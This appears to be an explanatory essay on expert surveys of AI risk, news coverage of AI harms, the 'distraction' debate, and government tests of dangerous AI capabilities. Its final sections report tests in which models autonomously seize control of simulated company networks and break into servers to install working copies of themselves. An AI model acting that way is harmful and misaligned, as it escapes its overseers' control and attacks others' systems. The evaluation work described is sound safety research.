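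The risks are not independent. Some categories overlap, so an attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped someone make could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Some risks also cause others. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Many also depend on how quickly AI improves.

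A shared cause like this can make a large difference to the chance of at least one catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI advances very fast, and that if it does, there is a 50% chance that any given one of the 18 risks will cause a catastrophe. If AI advances slowly, none of them will. Each risk then has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 20%, because catastrophes happen only if AI advances very fast.

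The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than 21.5%, the chance of the most likely one. If the risks tend to occur together, the combined chance should be between 21.5% and about 92%, but the ratings alone don't show where in that range. The researchers never asked the experts for a combined figure, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against calculating one from the separate ratings.

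### A million deaths or $100 billion

A harm counts as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, so a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state also counts. When several kinds of harm applied, the researchers told experts to use the highest level any of them reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with Queensland. A risk could therefore be rated highly without endangering lives.

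If losing $100 billion is as bad as a million deaths, each death is equivalent to a loss of $100,000. American regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, which would put a million deaths at over $10 trillion. By that measure, the financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the threshold for deaths. A loss of $100 billion is also less than 0.1% of the world's annual economic output.

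The team first set the threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. A $50 billion loss now falls in a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". The higher threshold also didn't fully solve the problem of harms that build up slowly. One expert thought it would be hard to keep the damage from AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, even with mitigations. Over five years, that would add up to $100 billion and count as a catastrophe without any sudden disaster.

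The published averages don't show how many experts were thinking of deaths, how many of money and how many of democracy, so it is easy to retell the results in different ways. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened by warning of harm that "could kill millions", put the odds at one in five, and gave the financial threshold only further down. PPC Land used the same study to complain about a debate that "has spent too long fixating on science-fiction scenarios". But experts in the study gave the highest chance of catastrophe to dangerous capabilities, which include deception by AI and AI that spreads copies of itself.

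Experts also disagreed about what AI should be compared with. One described a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function and so keeps them off transplant lists. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients could not get, it isn't clear how many deaths to blame on the formula. Vasco Grilo made a broader version of this point in a comment on Slattery's (2026) *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post announcing the study. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered harm from every cause, not just AI. If they hardly changed, experts might be linking AI to dangers that would exist without it. Future surveys could test this by asking half the experts about harm from AI and half about harm from any cause.

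### Beliefs, not frequencies

Saeri and colleagues write that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. A weather forecaster's 20% is calibrated if it rains on about a fifth of the days that get that forecast. There is no comparable track record for forecasts of AI catastrophes. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. If the experts all share the same mistake, the true chance could lie far outside that interval.

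An average can also hide disagreement. In a hypothetical case, if 60 of the 84 experts who claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks had put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other 24 had put it at 61%, the average would be 21%, a figure none of them gave. The researchers found that experts did disagree sharply over how many points to give the catastrophic level.

The format of the question may have raised the experts' estimates. In 2005 Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that people who divide probability among listed options lean towards giving each an equal share. With five levels of harm, an equal share is 20%, close to the highest ratings in the study. This can't be the whole explanation, since many risks scored well below 20%. But a lean towards equal shares would inflate the smallest probabilities most, which might help explain why no risk scored below 5%. The study's researchers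 could test this by giving half the experts a scale with more levels and comparing the two groups' estimates of the chance of a million deaths.

Comparisons with other forecasts are inconclusive. Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but by that standard a forecast of 2.1% would agree with one of 21%. Forecasters in tournaments have estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people by 2030. That threshold is 800 times higher than the study's and excludes financial losses, so the tournament forecasts don't refute the study. They do show that its 21.5% figure shouldn't be taken as the chance of something close to extinction.

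Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the study, told MIT Sloan that the nuclear and aviation industries would treat risks of this size as intolerable. Engineers in those industries base many of their estimates on component tests and records of past failures, so their estimates are of a different kind from the study's. His conclusion could still be right, because people have to make decisions about AI before any such record exists. Slattery told Burnham more modestly that these are the risks experts think are worth attention now.

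### Who answered, and who was missing

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists university researchers, risk managers at large companies, government policymakers and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes among its participants. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Almost all (98.9%) had worked on AI risk for at least two years. These participants know the subject, but people who think the dangers are exaggerated are less likely to have made a career of studying them.

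Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them took part. Others came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that people may be especially alarmed about the risks they specialise in. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

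Of the participants who gave a region, 79% were from North America or Europe, three people were from Latin America and two were from Africa. Only nine participants worked at a frontier AI company, so the results are weak evidence of what people building the most advanced systems believe. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but the study did not survey either group.

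### What AI researchers worried about in 2023

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts ran surveys in 2016 and 2022 that asked when AI would master various tasks. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, whether or not they worked on risk. About 15% of the people they contacted responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results.

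The team asked how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Respondents most often rated the scenarios below as deserving "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

| Scenario | Share with substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
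| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

The same subjects appear near the top of the 2025 study, but in a different order. False information came first in 2023, while the experts in the 2025 study thought it less likely to cause a catastrophe than several other risks. These results are compatible, since a researcher can be extremely concerned about deepfakes because they are already common, and still doubt that they will cause a catastrophe by 2030.

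The 2023 survey also shows how much wording affects estimates of extinction risk. Researchers gave a median of 5% when asked for the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Another group, asked for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, gave a median of 10%. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one way that advances in AI could cause it. The extra detail may have made the outcome easier to imagine. AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, so these answers are best treated as a record of opinion a year after ChatGPT appeared.

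### Why experts disagree

Severin Field looked for the reasons behind such answers in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He asked 111 AI experts how well they knew the main ideas in AI safety, which objections they accepted and how they reacted to arguments for concern. The experts fell into two broad groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control.

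Despite this split, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, as in Russell's example. The experts who were least worried tended to know least about such ideas.

Field concludes that clearer explanations of the basic concepts would help. His data fit that view, but they don't show whether learning about instrumental convergence makes people worry or people who already worry read more about it. An experiment could test this by giving a random half of a group of experts a good explanation of the concept and the other half an equally good account of the objections to it, then comparing how their estimates changed.

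If experts disagree because some see AI as a tool and others see it as an agent, counting more cases of fraud or discrimination won't settle the disagreement, since both groups can accept the same record of harm. They would learn more from evidence about whether AI systems stay under control as they become more capable.

### Experts and the public on the same questions

The Pew Research Center asked experts and the public many of the same questions for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Between August and October 2024, it surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts living in the United States, whom it found through lists of authors and presenters at AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public.

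Yet the two groups were about equally worried about some specific harms. The table shows the share of each group that was extremely or very concerned.

| Concern | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People get inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| AI makes biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| AI weakens connections between people | 57% | 37% |
| AI causes job losses | 56% | 25% |

The gap between experts and the public is largest on jobs. Experts may be less worried because they know more about what AI can't yet do, or because their own skills are in demand. Pew's results can't show which explanation is right, and neither would let us predict how many jobs will be lost. The results do suggest that more than half of American adults were already very worried about jobs before the 2026 arguments about doom, which Ethan Mollick says is crowding out the subject. His complaint may apply better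 to newspapers and governments than to the public.

Pew and the Delphi study also surveyed different kinds of experts. Pew counts someone who presents a new computer-vision method at a conference as an expert, even if they have no experience of assessing risk. Headlines about what "AI experts" think can differ because the surveys reached different professions.

### From a high rating to an overrated risk

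Of these surveys, the Delphi study comes closest to measuring expected harm, which anyone who calls a risk overrated has to estimate. But its top severity level covers everything from just over a million deaths to the death of all eight billion people. Suppose risk X has a 20% chance of killing a million people, or 200,000 expected deaths. Risk Y has only a 10% chance of a catastrophe, but one in a hundred of those catastrophes kills everyone and the rest kill a million. Y has about 8.1 million expected deaths, roughly forty times as many as X, even though its rated chance of catastrophe is half as high. The main argument about extinction concerns outcomes within that top level, so the ratings can't settle it.

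The ratings also leave out what people can do about each risk. Saeri and colleagues asked how much harm would remain if governments and companies took cost-effective steps, but did not specify the steps or their cost. With mitigations, the rating for competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points, more than the rating for power centralisation. This could mean that experts think competitive dynamics are easier to restrain, or that they had different policies in mind for the two risks. A government therefore can't use the result to decide where to spend additional money.

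In a 2023 survey by Grace and her colleagues, about 70% of researchers thought that research on reducing AI's risks should get more priority than it had. They considered the field as a whole under-recognised, but the result doesn't single out any risk. Someone worried about bias and someone worried about extinction could both have wanted more priority for this research but disagreed about how to spend the money. A better survey would show people how funding is currently divided among the risks and ask how they would divide it.

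## Which risks get the attention, and whether one crowds out another

Attention to AI risks is easier to measure than their expected harm, because it leaves a record in newspapers and journals. Several teams have counted which risks appear there.

### What the news covers

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language news about AI that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They obtained the text of 42,853 articles and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 that described a negative effect of AI. The model then summarised and categorised each effect. The categories' shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several kinds of harm.

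| Type of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, deception, election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
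| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water use | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about one article in fourteen, and economic harms, which the table includes under societal risks, appeared in about one in four. At least up to October 2024, then, these outlets reported economic harm much more often than existential risk, although Ethan Mollick complained in November 2026 that worry about the apocalypse leaves no room for the effect of AI on jobs. The figures are averages over almost three years, so existential risk may have had a much larger share in some weeks, such as those after the open letter of March 2023.

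Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand and found that GPT-4o had put 14.6% of them in a plainly wrong category. They reported results only for the six categories (out of twelve) in which the model found at least 70% of the cases that people had found. The categories they left out included "structure and power", so the published shares may miss much of the coverage of concentrated power. Errors of this size would matter less for existential risk. If the model found 70% of the real cases, and 65% of the cases it found were real, the true share would be 6.7% instead of 7.2%.

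In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers studied six countries over the same period. This time GPT-4o sorted the harms in 12,385 articles into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that combines published lists of AI risks, and its labels matched the human coders' much more closely than before. The table covers four of the seven risks and shows the share of each country's articles that reported each one.

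| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |

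Socioeconomic and environmental harm came first in the whole sample, but malicious use came first in four of the six countries. The overall ranking mostly reflects American news, because US outlets supplied 64% of the articles.

The MIT categories also make it hard to see how much coverage extinction gets, because they include it under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category appeared in 20% of the American articles, but the share about extinction was much lower. Within the category, left-leaning outlets wrote mainly about unreliable systems with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction.

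Discrimination has a similar problem. It appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. But the right-leaning outlets often meant bias against conservatives, while the left-leaning ones reported cases such as mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. People who agree that discrimination deserves more coverage could therefore want different articles.

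Existential risk accounts for 7.2% of the articles that report some harm, but only 2.8% of all 42,853 articles about AI. The first figure is the right one for comparing risks with each other, while the second would be suitable for judging the complaint that newspapers talk about AI in apocalyptic terms.

Both samples also leave out most paywalled articles, because the researchers could not download them. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied three paywalled newspapers, the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Graduate students coded 208 articles published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings, and a quarter mentioned bias, marginalisation or inequality. Only five warned of massive job losses, and only a few mentioned an existential threat to humanity. Both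 risks were nearly absent, so neither could have been crowding out the other.

Vicsek and her colleagues also recorded whom the articles quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% stressed its benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Emily Bender objected in 2026 that journalists too readily believe people from the industry who warn of disaster, though in 2021 and 2022 relying on the industry mostly made coverage more positive.

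*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) covers 12,924 articles from 12 sources and reports that North American news leans towards cautionary stories about AI. A cautionary story can be about a chatbot that invents facts or a machine that kills everyone, so this finding doesn't show which risk got the most attention.

### What researchers write about

About 2% of research papers on AI concern safety, according to a 2024 estimate by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University. The estimate counts work on making ordinary systems reliable as safety research, so the share on existential risk must be smaller.

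In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined whether AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers, who deal mostly with present harms such as bias. They analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. If the fields were the same size and researchers chose partners at random, about half would. Roughly 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields, so contact depends on a small number of people.

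These figures only measure co-authorship, and researchers can read and cite the work of people they never write with. The separation also doesn't show that the fields compete. They might have different funders, and then a grant to one would take nothing from the other.

The MIT AI Risk Repository began in 2024 with 43 published frameworks that classify the risks of AI. Only 2% of them mentioned the welfare and rights of AI systems. Competition between developers appeared in 12%, as did the loss of a shared sense of reality when false content spreads. The experts in the Delphi study took the last two much more seriously. They rated competition among the most severe risks, and Saeri and colleagues found that 21.6% of them put the loss of a shared reality among their top three concerns, not far behind the most popular choice.

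Both risks may therefore have been under-recognised by researchers, at least before 2025. The evidence is thin, because a framework counts as mentioning a risk whether the discussion is a line or a chapter long, and frameworks are a tiny part of the literature. Environmental harm may be similarly under-recognised in the news. It had the lowest share in the 27-country count, yet the few Delphi experts who rated it gave it a higher chance of catastrophe than false information received.

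Allaham and colleagues compared their six-country news sample with a later edition of the repository based on 56 frameworks. Malicious use ranked second in the news and third in the frameworks, 71% of which mentioned it. Misinformation ranked fifth in American news but last of the seven categories in the frameworks, 46% of which mentioned it. We can compare these ranks but not the percentages, because a framework is meant to list every risk, while a news story usually covers one or two.

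Even the ranks depend on definitions. In the MIT list, deliberate disinformation counts as malicious use, and "misinformation" covers only other false content, such as a chatbot's mistakes. Combining disinformation and misinformation into one category would move false information up the ranking, even with the same set of articles.

The order is different again in financial news. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used software to group financial news articles into 18 topics and kept the 14 that were sufficiently connected with harm from AI. When these topics were matched to the MIT categories, discrimination, human–computer interaction and AI system safety each got a weight of zero. Some financial journalists may still have mentioned discrimination, because scattered mentions disappear when software sorts articles by topic. But an investor who read only financial news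 would see almost nothing about discrimination, which appeared in more than a third of the articles from right-leaning American outlets.

### The distraction argument

People who say that talk of extinction pushes out present harms are making what philosophers call the distraction argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it from articles, blog posts and interviews. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so he has a side in the dispute. Their version has two premises and a conclusion:

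1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, it allows AI companies to frame public debate around future risks, and it leads politicians to focus their proposals on future systems.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.
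3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. They accept that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it could have both attracted the money and caused the alarm. On the second effect, they point out that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions while playing risks down.

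Their evidence against the other two effects comes from particular cases. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the image feature offline. That year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

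These cases show that companies and politicians sometimes deal with present harms while others talk about extinction. They don't show how often this happens, or whether companies and politicians would have done more about those harms without the talk of extinction. The causes of the growth in investment are also uncertain. ChatGPT may account for most of it and predictions of superintelligence for some.

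Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention to one risk doesn't always take attention away from another. They concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to remove prejudice from their training data, which might do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

Work on the two kinds of risk can also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make existential catastrophes more likely. Suppose AI-generated falsehoods destroy trust in health officials before a severe pandemic. Limiting the falsehoods would have reduced both kinds of risk. The more common such links are among present harms, the weaker the distraction argument becomes, but the paper leaves estimates of how likely such links are to later research.

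The distraction argument would hold without its four effects, as long as some budget of time or money is fixed. Suppose a parliamentary committee has ten hearings on AI and spends six on extinction, leaving four for everything else. If it would otherwise have spent all ten on present harms, extinction has crowded them out. But if alarm about extinction led the committee to double its hearings to twenty, and it spends twelve on extinction, eight are left. Extinction takes up 60% of the hearings in both cases, but present harms get twice as many hearings in the second.

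### An experiment with more than 10,000 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants saw headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present threats, such as discrimination or misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. The headlines were assigned at random, so differences between the groups' later answers can be attributed to them.

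The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, contrary to what the distraction argument predicts.

The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* gives more prominence to another result, that people worried much more about present risks, including biased decisions and job losses, than about future catastrophes. That result doesn't test whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present risks. Suppose catastrophe headlines had cut the share of people worried about bias from 80% to 70% and raised the share worried about extinction from 40% to 50%. More people would still have worried about bias, even though the headlines had distracted some people from it.

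The samples were large enough to rule out a big effect of this kind. If 10,000 people were split evenly among three experiments with three groups each, every group would have about 1,100 people, and the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 0.08 standard deviations. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, that is less than a tenth of a point. The experiments would very likely have detected a fall of a quarter of a point in concern about bias.

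However, people can rate every risk as very worrying, so a rating scale doesn't force them to trade one worry against another. A participant might stay extremely worried about bias and still move extinction above it on a list of government priorities. The Delphi study's question about top three concerns did force a choice. A new version of the experiment could too, by having participants divide a sum of money among several AI risks after reading the headlines.

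A few headlines in an online survey are also a much weaker influence than years of news. Participants in both countries had probably already read warnings about extinction, and any distraction those warnings caused would have affected all the groups equally. Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### Money, laws and editors

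Critics of talk about AI doom worry at least as much about institutions as about individual readers. Foundations have limited budgets and editors have limited front-page space, so either could neglect present harms even if the public remained just as concerned about them.

Much of the evidence on institutions dates from 2023. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a review, written late that year, of Google searches, grants and new policies. The reviewer compared the months before and after existential risk became prominent that spring. Searches rose for 11 of 14 topics, people and organisations connected mainly with present harms, including algorithmic bias and copyright. After allowing for general interest in AI, a statistical model linked greater interest in existential risk to slightly less interest in copyright and AI ethics, and slightly more in Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League,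 which campaigns against biased AI. It showed no clear link for the other ten. The model could not allow for every other event that might have affected the searches.

Some grants for work on present harms grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, raising the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over what period.

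So funding for work on present harms continued in the first months. But foundations often take a long time to decide on a grant, and some of these decisions may have been under way before existential risk made the news. The grants also don't show what share of all funding went to present harms, or whether that funding would have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. And because the figures are from 2023, they don't cover what funders did after the warnings of September 2026.

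Policy in 2023 gives some support to each side. In October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded. It dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, although existential risk had been in the news for months. A few days after the signing, the British government held an international summit on AI safety, where three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects connected with existential risk. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to misinformation, bias and automation. Present harms clearly got less attention at the summit, but we can't call this crowding out without knowing that the government would otherwise have held a summit about them.

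News coverage of AI, which reflects editors' choices, changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two people coded 400 sentences from news articles that used the language of danger, half from before the launch and half from after. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% by one coder's count, and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. Very broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sentences. Sentences about specific dangers such as fraud also became more common.

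The sentences about fraud became more common, when they should have become rarer if vague fears had been pushing out concrete ones. ChatGPT complicates the comparison because it gave fraudsters a new tool and journalists a new subject at the same time. Coverage of fraud might have grown even more if fewer articles had focused on vague threats.

*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sorts media reports of harm from AI into 14 themes and finds that some have a growing share of the coverage and others a shrinking one. The website of the OECD's incident monitor says that incidents get more media attention than before but have fallen as a share of all AI news. More talk of extinction could explain that fall, but so could more news about product launches, share prices and company results.

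The events of September 2026 allow a better test. Some newspapers gave Jacob Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed far more space than others. A researcher could check whether those newspapers cut their coverage of bias, fraud and jobs more over the next month than newspapers that largely ignored the story. Comparing newspapers in the same month would remove the effect of any event that all of them covered equally.

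### What films and stories do to opinions

Science fiction might influence which risks people take seriously. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that decades of science fiction have reinforced the habit of treating AI as if it had a human mind. People with that habit may find a machine rebellion easier to imagine than a biased credit score.

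*Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No*, published by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter in 2018, reports a survey experiment on "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust machines may enjoy those films more. The experiment reminded some respondents of popular culture before asking for their views. The reminder strengthened opposition among keen viewers of science fiction but had no such general effect on other respondents.

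So mentioning a film seems to matter most to people who know the genre well. This gives some support to Philip Ball's suspicion that old stories have prepared audiences to accept warnings about machines. But Young and Carpenter asked about a policy, and someone can oppose autonomous weapons on moral grounds without thinking they will soon exist or get out of control.

Stories can also make machines less frightening. Martina Mara and Markus Appel reported a small field experiment in 2015 in which people who read a science-fiction story before meeting a human-like robot called Telenoid found it less eerie than those who read a factual leaflet or nothing. A story's effect therefore depends on its content, and we can't assume that more science fiction means more fear.

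Neither experiment tested whether people dismiss a danger because it reminds them of a film, as those who complain that near inventions are called science fiction believe. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same description of a capability that already works in a laboratory, such as software that steers a drone to its target, but mentioning *The Terminator* to only one group. Both groups would then say when they expect armies to use the capability routinely. If the group that read about the film gave later dates, the comparison with fiction would have made the risk seem further away.

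## Tests of capabilities once called science fiction

When someone dismisses a danger because it resembles a film, the best answer is to test the capability itself. Researchers have now tested AI systems on five abilities that sound like film plots: taking over a company's network without human help, making working copies of themselves, helping a beginner produce a virus, out-arguing skilled persuaders, and doing the research that leads to better AI. Success in such a test puts an ability on the laboratory step of the readiness scale. Moving it higher requires evidence from outside the laboratory.

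### Taking over a company network

In 2024 the best AI models could barely complete hacking exercises for beginners, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's harder tests use simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from a first look around to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it.

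In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A long chain of steps is hard because one failure can stop the whole attack. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each step right and could not retry, it would finish all 32 steps only about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it would finish about 52% of the time. Real models can retry, but the arithmetic helps explain why steady improvement can look like a sudden jump on this kind of test.

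The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-defended company. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and much of the usual defensive software is missing. The model also is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

AISI has since tested newer models and built harder ranges. The table combines the April result with results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May) and the December figures from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

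| Range | Model | Reported | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (includes industrial equipment) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
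| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are much stronger evidence of a high success rate, since a model with a true rate below about 74% would rarely succeed every time.

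AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

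Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, and software on the machines monitors for attacks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers did not plant an attack route, so the models had to find their own way to administrative control of the research network.

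The models had some advantages. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and a set-up mistake gave them more access at the start than AISI intended, though it gave them no login details. No security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

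Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that, in other ways, Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. It had none of the neglected old equipment that builds up in them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Both statements can be true because some companies have a good security team and others have none.

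Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. AISI's measurements support his advice. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long it would take a human, and estimates the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

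The exact rate is uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and for most tasks AISI relies on experts' guesses about how long people would need. The newest models also complete nearly all the longest tasks, so AISI can no longer tell how long a task would have to be for them to start failing.

Autonomous takeover of a small company network has therefore reached the laboratory stage, including for well-built networks that nobody is defending. AISI hasn't yet published a test against active defenders.

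### Making working copies of itself

Ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves from one computer to another for decades, though Playtech's Romanian article *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* remarks that a program that does this seems to come from a film. Copying itself would be harder for an AI system because its data files are much larger and it needs a computer powerful enough to run them. But it might work out how to use a machine that its makers never planned for.

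AISI divided the problem into parts and built a set of tests called RepliBench. The tests cover obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's files, installing them on other computers, and keeping the copy running. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI reported that success on these tests had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, but cautioned that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

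The caution is reasonable even if a 60% success rate sounds high. If copying takes four stages and a model has a 60% chance of completing each, it will complete all four about 13% of the time. Some stages are also harder outside a test. In the early tests, models could start up rented servers but had difficulty passing identity checks and installing a copy that kept running.

Two experiments in 2026 tested the whole process of self-replication. According to Playtech, Palisade Research showed in May, in an experimental set-up, that AI models could break into vulnerable servers and install working copies of themselves on them, and that a copy could then do the same to another target.

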